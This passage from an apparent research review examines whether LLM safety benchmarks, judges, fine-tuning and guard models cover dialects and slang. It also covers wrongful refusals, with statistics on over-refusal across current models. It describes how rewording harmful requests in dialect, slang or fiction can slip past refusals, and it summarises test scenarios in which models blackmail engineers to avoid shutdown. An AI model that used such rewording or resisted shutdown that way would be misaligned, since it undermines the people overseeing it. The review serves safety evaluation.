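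Neither threshold is clearly correct. People could choose one by reading pairs of requests at different distances and judging at what distance the two requests stop testing the same thing. Golchin and Wetter treated requests as near-identical at a similarity of 0.95, or a distance of 0.05. Even 0.4 is loose by comparison, although embedding models differ in how far apart they place texts.

The score also depends on which model writes the requests and on the size of the test set. When Lu and colleagues used a different model, coverage of SORRY-Bench at 0.6 fell from 93.13% to 80.01%. A larger test set is more likely to contain a request close to any given reference request. In one run, POLARIS generated 28,660 requests for about $70.

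### How a good score can hide a missing dialect

Developers usually train embedding models to place texts with the same meaning close together, however they are worded. This helps search engines match a question to an answer that shares few of its words, but it also reduces the differences between registers. A request in Scots and the same request in standard English may therefore be closer together than two standard English requests about different crimes.

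A test set can score high on coverage while missing a dialect entirely, either because the embedding model places the dialect close to standard English or because the dialect makes up a small part of the reference set. Suppose a reference set contains 1,000 equally weighted requests, 50 of them in Scots, and the test set contains the same 1,000 requests, all in standard English. If the embedding model places each Scots request within 0.2 of its standard English version, coverage at a threshold of 0.4 is 100%. If the model instead places every Scots request more than 0.4 from every test request, coverage is still 95%, which most readers would consider good.

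The effect varies between embedding models and dialects. When a model doesn't know a dialect's spellings, the vectors may shift a lot. Kim and colleagues could shift a vector just as far by adding random typing errors, so a large distance doesn't prove that a set contains a dialect. A researcher could check an embedding model by comparing the distance between the same request in two registers with the distance between different requests in one register. If the first distance is much smaller, the coverage score mostly reflects topics.

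Measures designed for style have problems of their own. Lu and colleagues labelled every word in a request by its part of speech, such as noun or verb, and counted how many requests had a unique sequence of labels:

style diversity = number of different part-of-speech sequences ÷ number of requests

All eight datasets scored between 0.95 and 1.00. SORRY-Bench scored 1.00, although its base requests are all commands. Nearly any dataset will score close to 1, because two 15-word sentences rarely have exactly the same sequence, and adding one adjective creates a new one.

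### Grids of topics and registers

A grid avoids some of these problems by treating topic and style separately. Rainbow Teaming, a 2024 method for generating test prompts, fills a grid that has types of risk along one side and styles of attack along the other. An empty cell shows which combination is missing.

Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak-Zero*, give a formula for a similar grid of policy categories and languages:

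coverage = cells with more than N distinct successful prompts ÷ (categories × languages)

The measure uses 14 categories and eight languages, which makes 112 cells. A prompt is successful if it gets an unsafe answer, and N is 1,000 successful prompts out of 10,000 attempts per cell. The score rises when researchers search more thoroughly for failures, but also when the model is less safe, so a perfectly safe model would score 0 however thoroughly they tested it.

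To describe a test set instead of a model, a researcher can count requests and replace languages with registers:

grid coverage = cells with at least m requests ÷ (topics × registers)

SORRY-Bench has 44 topics and 20 rewordings, which make 880 cells with ten requests each, so its coverage is 100% for any m up to 10. But this measure doesn't account for variation within a label. "Uncommon dialects" is a single column, and it would look full even if all its requests were in the same dialect.

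A full cell can also contain text that no speaker would write. Hu and colleagues measure how closely test prompts resemble real ones by using perplexity, which is high when a language model finds a text hard to predict. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on English prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. They then calculated

fidelity = average over categories of (perplexity of real prompts ÷ perplexity of test prompts)

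A higher score is meant to show a closer resemblance, but it could be misleading for an uncommon register. If ShareGPT contains little Singlish, a model trained on it will predict genuine Singlish poorly and give it a low score, while a stilted translation into standard English could score higher. A fairer test would compare Singlish prompts with real Singlish writing.

### How many tests each cell needs

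Ten requests can show that a cell has a serious problem, but they can't show that it is safe. If the true unsafe-response rate is p, the probability of no unsafe answers in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a model fails none of 60 tests, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 4.9%, so it could still fail on about one request in 20. With ten tests, as in each cell of SORRY-Bench, the limit is 26%. Lowering it to 1% takes 299 tests without a failure.

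Fifty registers and 12 types of harm make 600 combinations, and running 300 tests on each takes 180,000 tests. Measuring register gaps also requires plain requests for comparison, but all the registers can share the same 3,600, which is 300 for each type of harm.

At the rate Lu and colleagues report for POLARIS, generating 180,000 requests would cost less than $450. Checking them would take 3,000 hours if a speaker of its register spent one minute on each request. Reading the tested model's answers would take additional time.

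The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and that none fails. Three hundred variations on five questions provide much less evidence than 300 different questions. A single unsafe answer in 300 raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%. To bring it back to 1%, the researcher would need about 470 tests in total, with no further failures.

The confidence level also applies to each cell separately. If the true rate were exactly 1% in all 600 cells, about 29 of them would show no failures in 300 tests. A developer who treats every cell with no failures as safe should expect some mistakes.

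Testing each register with 300 requests spread over all 12 types of harm would take only 15,000 tests. The results would put an upper limit on the average failure rate for a register, but not on the rate for each type of harm. A model that fails 12% of the time on one type and never on the other 11 has an average failure rate of 1%.

### Estimating how much is still unseen

A grid can't include a register that its designers have never come across. The Good-Turing estimate, a statistical method for samples that miss rare types, can show how often such registers turn up:

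probability that the next request is in an unseen register ≈ registers seen exactly once ÷ number of requests

Suppose people label the registers in 2,000 logged requests and find 40 registers that appear only once. Dividing 40 by 2,000 gives an estimate that about 2% of new requests will be in registers missing from the sample.

This works because a request picked at random from the 2,000 can be treated as the next one to arrive. Its register is missing from the other 1,999 only if it is one of the 40 requests whose register appeared once, and the chance of that is 40 in 2,000.

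The 2% is a share of requests rather than registers, so it could come from one register that the sample missed or from hundreds of very rare ones. The estimate is also uncertain by at least half a percentage point in either direction, because another sample of 2,000 would contain a different number of registers seen once.

The estimate depends heavily on the labels. If the annotators put those 40 requests under "other dialects", no register appears only once and the estimate falls to zero, although the requests are the same. If they give each village's speech its own label, the estimate is much higher.

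The method also assumes that requests arrive independently from a stable population. In WildChat, 2% of the people who asked for fiction accounted for more than 80% of the fiction conversations, so a sample of users would be better than a sample of requests. Logs leave out people who stopped using a chatbot because it didn't understand them. Slang changes, so an estimate from last year's logs will miss words that have appeared since.

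Untested registers can account for more unsafe responses than tested ones. Suppose a model responds unsafely to at most 1% of harmful requests in every tested register, and 2% of harmful requests come from untested registers, where the rate is unknown. In the worst case, the model responds unsafely to all of those, and the overall rate is 0.98 × 1% + 2%, or about 3%, with two-thirds of it from untested registers.

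### How much the judge matters

All these calculations treat the judge's labels as correct. In their 2026 audit, Latif and colleagues used two judges on the base requests from SORRY-Bench. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled answers as safe or unsafe, while SORRY-Bench's own judge, based on Mistral 7B, labelled them by whether they fulfilled the request.

| Model | Unsafe, according to Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fulfilled, according to SORRY-Bench's judge |
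|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.4% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.8% | 18.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 23.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.7% | 13.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 12.3% | 28.2% |
| VibeThinker-3B | 14.5% | 38.5% |

GPT-5.5's rate is five times as high with one judge as with the other. Sampling error can't explain this, because the 95% confidence interval around 3.4% runs only from about 2.1% to 5.5%. Part of the difference comes from the rules, since an answer can fulfil a request in SORRY-Bench without being dangerous. The ranking also changes, with Qwen2.5-1.5B looking less safe than the three commercial models in one column and safer than all three in the other.

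Even the 3.4% rate counts blocked and empty answers as safe, and these made up 20.7% of GPT-5.5's results. Among the answers that Haiku read, the rate was 4.3%.

In a separate comparison, Latif and colleagues had Haiku, Opus and GPT judges label the same answers. Haiku and Opus agreed on 87%, which sounds high. But most answers were safe, and two judges that both label most answers safe will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

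κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Haiku labelled about 23% of the answers unsafe and Opus about 11%. If their labels were unrelated, they would still agree on 0.23 × 0.11 + 0.77 × 0.89, or about 71%, of the answers. They actually agreed on 87%, which gives a kappa of about 0.55, close to the published 0.56, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Each judge was much more consistent with itself, with values from 0.89 to 0.96, so a judge can give repeatable labels that are wrong. In 134 of 246 disagreements, only Haiku labelled the answer unsafe, often because the answer discussed a harmful subject at length.

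Latif and colleagues conclude that judges agree more on how models rank for safety than on their absolute unsafe rates, and report rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.98. However, the three versions of OLMo 3 in their example rank in a different order under each judge. One version has the highest unsafe rate of the three with Haiku as the judge (67%) and the lowest with GPT (31%).

Other studies also found that the number of answers judged unsafe varied with the judge model. Singhania and colleagues got unsafe-answer rates four to five times lower with Llama Guard 3 than with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When they read the conversations, they found that Llama Guard had missed many unsafe answers. Lu and colleagues tested Llama 2 on the POLARIS requests and counted 148 unsafe answers with Llama Guard 3 as the judge and 1,678 with HarmBench's judge.

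A count of zero unsafe answers may reflect a fault in the measurement. When Lu and colleagues used five judges to assess Mistral 7B's answers to AdvBench, four labelled between 184 and 218 answers as unsafe, and the fifth, GPT-4.1, labelled none. The study doesn't explain this, but a technical fault seems more likely than a real disagreement about every answer. Someone who used only GPT-4.1 as a judge could have concluded that Mistral 7B was safe.

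### Checking the judge in each register

A judge that is equally inaccurate everywhere distorts every rate in a similar way. The more serious problem for measuring register gaps is a judge whose accuracy changes with the register. For any group of answers,

measured rate = (share of harmful answers caught × true rate) + (share of harmless answers wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of requests in both plain prose and a dialect, and the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers in each. If the judge catches 90% of the harmful answers in plain prose but only 60% in the dialect, the measured rates of harmful answers are 10.8% and 7.8%. The model then appears 3 percentage points safer in the dialect, even though the true rates are equal.

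The error can also go the other way. If the judge catches 90% of the harmful answers in both registers but wrongly flags 8% of the harmless dialect answers, the dialect's measured rate is 16.2%, and the study reports a false register gap of more than 5 points.

Harmful answers that the judge misses also increase the number of tests needed. If a judge catches 60% of harmful answers, 60 tests with no detected failures are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 8%, instead of 5%. Showing that the rate is at most 1% then takes about 500 tests per cell.

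Two studies give good reason to expect such variation. When Luo and colleagues checked their fan fiction results, they found that 48 of 100 answers the judges had labelled safe were harmful. Alloula and colleagues found that judges did better on prompts with new slang when given an explanation of the term, and that removing the written safety policy changed the judges' accuracy by only about 0.02 on average. A judge can therefore do well on a standard test by relying on what it learned in training, so its score doesn't show how it will handle a register that was rare in that training.

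Preparing answers for a judge can cause further errors. Singhania and colleagues had all non-English answers translated into English first. The judge handles English well, but a translation can lose the slang term or local reference that made an answer harmful. In one experiment, Latif and colleagues shortened long answers to the first 4,000 and last 2,000 characters, so a story with usable instructions only in the middle could pass as safe.

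To validate a judge, people who know the register have to read a sample of its answers, including ones the judge labelled safe, since any missed harm will be there. They can then estimate both kinds of error and correct the measured rate:

estimated true rate = (measured rate − share wrongly flagged) ÷ (share caught − share wrongly flagged)

For the dialect with a measured rate of 7.8%, this gives (7.8 − 2) ÷ (60 − 2), which recovers the true 10%.

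It is hard to find enough harmful answers to measure what share of them a judge catches. If the judge catches about 80%, estimating that figure to within 10 percentage points takes roughly 60 harmful answers in each register. When only 5% of answers are harmful, the readers would have to read about 1,200 randomly chosen answers to find 60, or 60,000 answers for 50 registers.

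## Training and filtering methods that extend coverage

A developer who finds a register gap can add refusals in that register, generate training text in many styles, teach the model why it should refuse, or check the model's output before the user sees it. Any of these can lower the unsafe-response rate in the registers the developer considered. New slang and unlisted dialects keep appearing, so it matters just as much whether the improvement extends to registers the developer didn't include.

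### Adding examples in the missing language

The most direct fix is to further train the model, through supervised fine-tuning, on harmful requests in the missing register paired with refusals. The training data also needs harmless requests in that register paired with helpful answers, or the model may learn to refuse any request written in it.

Azime and colleagues fine-tuned Tiny Aya Earth, a small multilingual model, on prompts and suitable replies in their ten African languages, with 948 to 980 training prompts per language. They then asked it to label new prompts as safe or unsafe. Its weighted F1, which averages the scores for the two labels according to how common each is, rose from 75.5% to 86.8% in these languages. This score measures labelling rather than refusal, but the training pairs contained no safety labels, so learning when to refuse seems to have improved the model's recognition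 of harm. When a judge model graded the replies, fewer were garbled and more were proper refusals.

The same training had a different effect on AfriqueQwen3.5 4B, a model adapted to African languages. It mainly improved how the model labelled English translations of the prompts, raising F1 from 41.8% to 82.0%. For both models, the test prompts described new situations in the same ten languages, so the results can't show whether the improvement would extend to other languages.

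Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, tested transfer between languages more directly. They looked for neurons, the units inside a model, that contribute strongly to refusals but little to ordinary answers. They then looked for links between these neurons in neighbouring layers. English shared some of these links with each of the nine other languages they studied. When the researchers disabled the shared links in Qwen3-8B, its unsafe-response rate in languages other than English rose from 32.5% to 91.7% on a multilingual version of AdvBench. Disabling the same number of random links hardly changed the rate. Refusals in different languages therefore depend partly on the same components.

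The researchers then trained only the parameters involved in English refusals, less than 1% of each model. They compared training on English examples alone with training that also included translations. These are the average unsafe-response rates:

| Model and test set | Before training | English examples only | English and other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, multilingual AdvBench | 3.80% | 1.16% | 0.19% |
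| Gemma 2 9B, MultiJail | 12.32% | 3.87% | 2.29% |
| Qwen3-8B, multilingual AdvBench | 22.79% | 5.88% | 1.82% |
| Qwen3-8B, MultiJail | 15.17% | 23.39% | 8.29% |

Training on English examples alone made Gemma much safer in both tests but did not help Qwen on MultiJail. It may not have made Qwen worse there either, because Qwen's two starting figures in the table may be swapped. In another comparison, which covers two more languages, Miao and colleagues report rates of 28.11% on MultiJail and 14.42% on the multilingual AdvBench for untrained Qwen. If the table's figures are swapped, English-only training left the MultiJail rate almost unchanged.

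The choice of which parameters to train may have mattered as much as the added languages in the fall to 8.29%. Qwen's MultiJail rate was 24.48% when the researchers trained all of its parameters, and 23.67% when they trained every refusal-related neuron, whether or not it was linked to others. Both of these runs appear to have used the multilingual examples too. The 8.29% run is worth repeating to see whether the result holds.

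Gemma also improved in languages missing from its safety training. The researchers left out one language at a time, trained the model on the rest, and tested it on the one left out. Across five languages, the average MultiJail rate fell from 10.10% to 3.87%. It fell more for Nepali (13.65% to 2.86%) than for Bengali (13.02% to 7.30%).

This is good evidence of transfer between languages, but transfer to a dialect or community slang may be harder. Azime and colleagues point out that MultiJail's translated prompts lack local and cultural grounding. Refusals learned in standard Arabic only partly carried over to Arabizi, even though both are forms of Arabic.

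### Generating dialect and style automatically

Native speakers' time is expensive, so developers often ask a language model to rewrite existing requests in many styles. The developer supplies a plain request, describes the style, discards rewrites that changed the meaning, and pairs the rest with refusals. This can produce examples for hundreds of combinations of topic and style in a day, but their quality is limited by how well the model can write in each style.

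*LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) used the method to produce part of the training data for a Singapore guard model. GPT-4o mini turned comments from local forums into chatbot requests, with instructions to keep the tone and use local terms. One example in those instructions turns a standard question about places to eat into "where can I find the best makan spots in Singapore, leh?" This adds a Malay word for eating and a Singlish particle but keeps standard English grammar. A model trained on many sentences like this could learn to recognise a few obvious markers without learning how people drop pronouns, switch languages or refer to local events.

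Translation caused a more serious problem. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o mini translate the Singlish comments into Malay and Tamil. On Tamil texts, a classifier trained only on Singlish had an F1 of 50.9. Adding the translations reduced this to 23.1, and training only on the Tamil translations gave 21.2. After reading some of the translations, the researchers suspected that GPT-4o mini had removed the toxicity or misinterpreted the context. If an insult becomes harmless in translation but keeps its "harmful" label, the classifier learns from a mislabeled example.

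The generator's safety training can distort the data in a similar way. Azime and colleagues chose Grok 3 to write their African scenarios partly because other models sometimes refused to write about sensitive topics. Softened wording is harder to notice than a refusal because the generator still produces the requested number of examples. Generators will also leave out slang that appeared after their training.

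These problems will not show up in a test written by the same generator as the training data. Suppose 30% of real requests in a dialect contain features that the generator never produces. A model could refuse every synthetic request and still fail on all of that 30%. The image filter that improved after training on a small amount of synthetic dialect data has not yet passed a test with real speakers.

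Tan and colleagues found real local text far more useful than general safety data. With the same type of classifier, training on Singaporean comments alone gave an average F1 of 80.3%, while training on public English datasets alone gave 45.3%. Combining them gave 81.5%. The researchers also dropped some English datasets because adding them lowered the score by as much as 30%. In the final training set, 78% of the texts were real comments and only 8% were synthetic requests. A small sample from real speakers may therefore be more useful than a large synthetic one, with generated text adding topics that the sample lacks.

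### Teaching the reason for a refusal

A refusal can be a stock phrase, such as "I can't help with that", an explanation of what is wrong with the request, or both. An explanation gives the model more to learn from. If it learns that counterfeiting defrauds people, it might apply that to a request that never uses the word "counterfeit".

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, compared these components. They took 256 harmful requests with refusals and made a version of each reply with only the stock phrase, one with only the reason, and one with both. They fine-tuned separate copies of several models on each version, together with 1,024 ordinary instructions. These are the unsafe-response rates for two of the models:

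| Model and training replies | AdvBench | WildJailbreak | Average of four harder test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, phrase only | 3% | 24% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, phrase and reason | 2% | 19% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reason only | 2% | 17% | 20% |
| Mistral 7B, phrase only | 5% | 33% | 27% |
| Mistral 7B, phrase and reason | 1% | 16% | 16% |
| Mistral 7B, reason only | 4% | 16% | 15% |

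Mistral gave half as many unsafe answers to WildJailbreak's indirect requests when its training replies included a reason. Llama improved less. Removing the stock phrase as well barely changed safety on the harder test sets, but it reduced wrongful refusals.

The harder sets mix several kinds of disguise, so the study did not measure a gap for any particular register. Replies with reasons are also longer, which gives the model more text to learn from. Still, the result suggests that reasons can help with wording outside the training examples. Repeating the experiment with paired requests in slang and dialect would take few resources.

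Another part of the study showed how a stock phrase can become tied to a word. Kim and Kim chose five words, including "steal" and "shoot", and for each one trained a model whose replies contained the stock phrase only when the request contained that word. The "shoot" model answered 72% of harmless questions containing the word, compared with 88% for the model trained only on reasons. For "steal", the figures were 52% and 64%. The rate fell for all five words, though there were only 50 questions per word. If the refusal depends on the word, someone may avoid the refusal by using a slang term for the same act.

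*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) tested training on reasons in a different setting, fictional dilemmas in which a model might, for example, blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down. Training older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced the models' own misbehaviour in one such test to about zero. Training directly on cases resembling the test improved scores on that test but not the results of separate audits.

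Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, an outside summary, reports that training on good responses without ethical deliberation reduced blackmail from 22% to 15%, while including the deliberation reduced it to 3%. It adds that about 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples resembling the test. Anthropic also trained models on documents about its rules for Claude and on stories about a well-behaved AI. According to a passage quoted on the link blog skybrian-links, these cut misbehaviour by more than a factor of three, although they were unrelated to the test scenario.

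Teaching a model the reasons for refusing can help it handle new situations without helping it recognise harmful requests in new registers. For example, a model can understand why blackmail is wrong and still not recognise a request for help with it in an unfamiliar dialect. Reasons should help most when the model understands the wording but treats a story or a historical question as permission to answer.

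Earlier training also affects how widely a model generalises from its fine-tuning examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about their intended behaviour before the usual fine-tuning on examples. Two models given identical examples could adopt different values, depending on the documents they had been trained on first. Two developers could therefore use the same refusal examples and end up with models whose refusals have gaps in different registers.

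Anthropic's experiments show that training can transfer broadly. But training directly on cases similar to the test did not improve results on the separate audits, so developers still have to check for transfer in each register.

### Reasoning before the answer

Switching on a model's reasoning mode might seem to offer the same benefit without new safety data, because the model has time to work out what the slang means and what could go wrong. In small models, however, Latif and colleagues found the opposite effect. They sent 1,636 harmful requests to four sizes of Qwen3, with the reasoning mode off and on:

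| Size of Qwen3 | Unsafe, reasoning off | Unsafe, reasoning on | Change where both modes gave an answer (points) | Probability of such an uneven split by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% | +6.2 | under 0.001 |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% | +9.2 | under 0.001 |
| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% | +3.2 | under 0.001 |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% | +1.7 | 0.05 |

The model's parameters were the same in both modes, so differences in training cannot explain the increases. The increase for the largest model could be due to chance. When the researchers also counted unsafe material in the reasoning, the rate rose by 5 to 13 points, and chance is very unlikely to explain that rise at any model size.

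Latif and colleagues suggest that completing the task conflicts with refusing it, but they did not test this. Better reasoning may also turn a vague answer into a usable one. As scored by SORRY-Bench's judge, the 8B model's fulfilment rate rose much more, from 37.1% to 58.6%. With reasoning on, this model averaged 61.9% across the six reworded writing styles, only about 3 points higher than for the base requests. Its high fulfilment rate in every wording was a bigger problem than the gap between registers.

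Training a model to reason specifically about safety has given better results. Latif and colleagues summarise STAR-1, a study in which fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples of safety reasoning raised its average safety rate from 45.4% to 93.3%. In another study they cite, similar training cut the unsafe-response rate from 66% to 12% on requests that an automated attacker had repeatedly reworded.

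Their own method for VibeThinker-3B used only 30 training requests, half of them harmful. At each step, a program made 30 slightly altered copies of the model and scored each one. Scores rose for safe replies to harmful requests and helpful replies to harmless ones, and fell for unsafe reasoning, even when the final answer was a refusal. The program then moved the model towards the better copies while pulling it back towards its original parameters to protect its other abilities. During training, the researchers instructed the model to decide first whether a request was safe. They removed this instruction for testing, so the model no longer had the kind of safety reminder that had made unsafe answers to fan fiction prompts less common.

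On 200 new harmful requests, with eight replies to each, the unsafe-response rate fell from 15.4% to 9.9%. Accuracy on mathematics problems barely changed, from 93.0% to 92.5%. The improvement also seems to extend to wordings the model was not trained on. On SORRY-Bench, the fulfilment rate fell from 38.5% to 19.0% for the base requests and from 29.0% to 14.3% on average across all 20 rewordings. The six writing styles averaged 17.6%, slightly below the new base rate, although slang remained above it.

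This is the most direct evidence that a repair can extend to untrained registers, but it comes from one training run on one small model, and the tests before and after training may have used different settings. The main test also used the judge model that provided the training scores. SORRY-Bench's separate judge scored the rewordings, which makes it less likely that the model only learned to score well with the judge used in training.

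### Local guard models

A company that uses someone else's model often can't retrain it, but it can add its own guard model. LionGuard 2 is a guard model small enough to maintain without specialised hardware. An embedding model from OpenAI converts each text into 3,072 numbers. A classifier with 0.85 million parameters uses these numbers to estimate whether the text is harmful and which of six categories it belongs to. The embedding model stays fixed, so retraining the classifier takes less than two minutes. The Singapore government uses the system on its platform for AI safeguards.

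Embedding models tend to place texts with similar meanings close together. This can hide a missing dialect in a coverage score, but it is useful in a filter. LionGuard 2 had almost no training text purely in Chinese, Malay or Tamil. It still scored between 78 and 88 in Chinese and Malay, and 66.6 in Tamil, on RabakBench, whose team overlapped with LionGuard 2's.

LionGuard 2 scored 88.1 in Singlish, while the best of the general guard models listed earlier scored 82. However, flagging every text would have scored about 87. In Tamil, Qwen3Guard did much better than LionGuard 2, scoring 83. On the LionGuard developers' own test set, LionGuard 2 scored 77.0 and the next best filter scored 57.1, but GPT-4o mini wrote more than half of those texts, as well as the synthetic training requests.

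The filter specialises in Singaporean text but also works on other text. It caught 73.7% of the harmful prompts in SORRY-Bench, compared with 62.5% for Llama Guard 3. Misspellings and odd punctuation lowered its Singlish score by only 1.5 points, compared with about 12 for OpenAI's filter.

Azime and colleagues trained similarly small classifiers, with 270 million parameters, for African languages, and these did about as well as some models 30 times larger. They also trained a classifier to recognise refusals in those languages. It scored over 90, while an existing multilingual classifier scored under 70. Developers need a refusal classifier like this to test any of these methods, because a program that searches for English phrases can miss a refusal in Yoruba.

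### Checking answers instead of requests

A guard model can check the answer as well as the request, and the answer may be easier to judge. For example, someone can ask for a forged medical certificate with a single slang word that wasn't in the guard model's training data. A useful reply has to contain the certificate, with a doctor's name, a diagnosis and dates, so the guard model can judge the reply without interpreting the slang.

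The earlier measurements inside Llama 3.1 8B fit this argument, because the harm signal missing from reworded requests appeared in the answers. That signal may partly reflect conspicuous vocabulary, but an output filter can use that vocabulary too.

How much a second check helps depends on whether it fails on the same cases as the first. If the two checks fail independently, and the chatbot answers every request it receives,

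share of harmful requests answered = (1 − share blocked at the request) × (1 − share blocked at the answer)

Suppose the first check blocks 90% of harmful requests in plain English and 50% in a dialect, while the second blocks 80% of harmful answers in plain English. If the two checks' misses are independent and the chatbot always answers in plain English, 2% of the plain English requests and 10% of the dialect requests succeed. If it answers dialect requests in the dialect and the second check blocks only 50% of those answers, 25% succeed. If both checks miss exactly the same cases, the second adds nothing and 50% succeed.

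The advantage shrinks when the answer uses the same register as the request. In Miao and colleagues' examples, the models answered Afrikaans, Swahili and Korean requests in the same language, so an output filter would have had to understand those languages too. A chatbot asked for a story usually writes one, with any usable instructions spread through dialogue and description. A researcher who read fan fiction replies that judge models had labelled safe found that almost half were harmful.

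A filter needs to read the question and answer together, because an answer that looks harmless on its own, such as "Yes, twice a day", could be good medical advice or encouragement to hurt someone. In a long roleplay, it may also need many earlier turns. A filter that waits for the complete answer delays every reply, while one that checks as the model writes may act only after the user has seen part of the answer.

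If users can see the model's reasoning, the filter has to check that too. On one test set, Latif and colleagues found unsafe material in the reasoning for 20.8% of VibeThinker-3B's responses, while 18.3% of its final answers were unsafe.

An output filter can only block bad replies, so developers still have to train the chatbot itself to give good ones. For example, if a child asking for homework help mentions being hurt, blocking a careless answer leaves the child without a response.

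## Wrongful refusals in the same communities

Filters and refusal training can also stop people who mean no harm. A wrongful refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request, can come from the same gap in the training data that leads a model to answer a harmful one.

### How one gap produces both errors

Suppose "poison" has become a trigger word for a model because it appears in the training data almost only in requests that are refused. Players of a fantasy game use the word constantly for potions and spells, so the model refuses some of their harmless questions. If a player who wants to hurt someone uses the group's slang instead, the model may answer. The training data lack both the players' harmless uses of the word and harmful requests in their slang.

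Adding only the harmful requests to refusal training can increase wrongful refusals. When GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to refuse harmful questions about the past, it also began refusing many harmless ones.

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, argue that false alarms and missed harm have one cause, which is that systems judge a message by its surface form instead of what it does. They tested five open systems in 11 languages on HateCheck, a set of short statements for testing hate speech filters, and its multilingual version. The harmless statements resembled hate speech. Some named a social group, for example, or quoted abuse in order to object to it. The hateful ones contained no slurs, swearing or explicit insults. These are the results for four systems in two languages:

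| System | Harmless flagged, English | Hateful missed, English | Harmless flagged, Arabic | Hateful missed, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of offensive words | 52.7% | 60.7% | 4.3% | 100.0% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% | 42.1% | 43.9% | 51.7% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 26.2% | 8.6% | 28.7% | 63.4% |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% | 0.7% | 69.0% | 15.9% |

The word list raised few false alarms in Arabic because it matched very little of the text. It also caught none of the hateful statements in Arabic, so a report that covered only false alarms would make the list look fairest in that language.

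PolyGuard, a guard model trained in 17 languages, missed hateful statements and flagged harmless ones more often in Arabic than in English. Changing its threshold would reduce one error but increase the other. To reduce both, the model would have to get better at telling hateful statements from harmless ones. Given a random statement of each kind, it scored the hateful one as more harmful 87% of the time in English but only 59% in Arabic. Guessing would give 50% in either language. Native speakers could tell the Arabic statements apart, averaging 86% accuracy across the two kinds.

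Developers built both guard models to screen requests to chatbots, not to moderate hate speech. Sabadin and colleagues have a commercial interest, because all three work for or advise a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour. Others can check their figures, which come from public models and test sets, but the team did not test whether a system that judges behaviour would do better.

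### Rates on current benchmarks

Researchers measure wrongful refusals with sets of harmless prompts that look dangerous. In a screening published in September 2026, Jordan sent six models the prompts from several of these sets, along with some harmful prompts. The table shows how often each model itself wrote a refusal. StrongREJECT is a set of harmful requests, so a high refusal rate on it is desirable.

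| Model | XSTest (harmless) | OR-Bench-Hard (harmless) | FalseReject (harmless) | StrongREJECT (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 80.8% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 94.9% |

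The rates run from 0.4% to 2.8% on XSTest, an older set, and from 15.2% to 45.2% on FalseReject. The XSTest rates alone would suggest that developers have almost solved the problem. Researchers choose the prompts in both sets for their resemblance to harmful ones, so neither range shows how often ordinary users are wrongly refused. Jordan also does not break the results down by register, so they give no rate for fan fiction or dialect.

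Models that refuse harmful requests equally often can differ in how often they wrongly refuse harmless ones. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the same share of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT, but GPT-5 mini refused about 10 percentage points more of the harmless requests in FalseReject.

The table leaves out requests that a separate classifier blocked. On OR-Bench-Hard, the classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts sent to Opus 5 and the model refused another 6.2%, so the classifier accounted for 73.7% of the refusals a user would have seen. Retraining Opus 5 could not remove those blocks. The classifier blocked a slightly smaller share of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT (16.3%), perhaps because it targets a few topics rather than harm in general.

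Asking again does not reliably help. Jordan took the harmless prompts that each model had refused and sent them to it four more times. Depending on the model, 1.9% to 15.0% of these prompts received a mixture of refusals and answers, or 21.8% to 34.5% under a looser rule for counting disputed replies.

### African American English and toxicity filters

Much of the early evidence on dialect comes from toxicity filters, which score how offensive a text is. Sabadin and colleagues summarise two studies from 2019. Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common hate speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. People who were told a tweet's likely dialect before labelling it were less likely to call it offensive, so part of the problem came from the human labels. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on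 five datasets and found racial bias with all five.

Newer language models show a similar tendency. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) gave 19 models 20 short messages, each written in both standard American English and African American English. Eighteen models labelled the African American English versions toxic more often than the standard versions, and the average increase across all 19 was about 9 percentage points. Törnberg made the African American English versions by applying documented features of the dialect, so they may contain more of those features than speakers typically use.

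A model that rates a dialect as more toxic will not necessarily refuse its speakers more often. In the experiment on dialect and stated identity, Gemma's refusals rose mainly when users stated their race. The ratings have a more direct effect when a model filters content or labels training data for a filter.

### Reclaimed slurs and the names of groups

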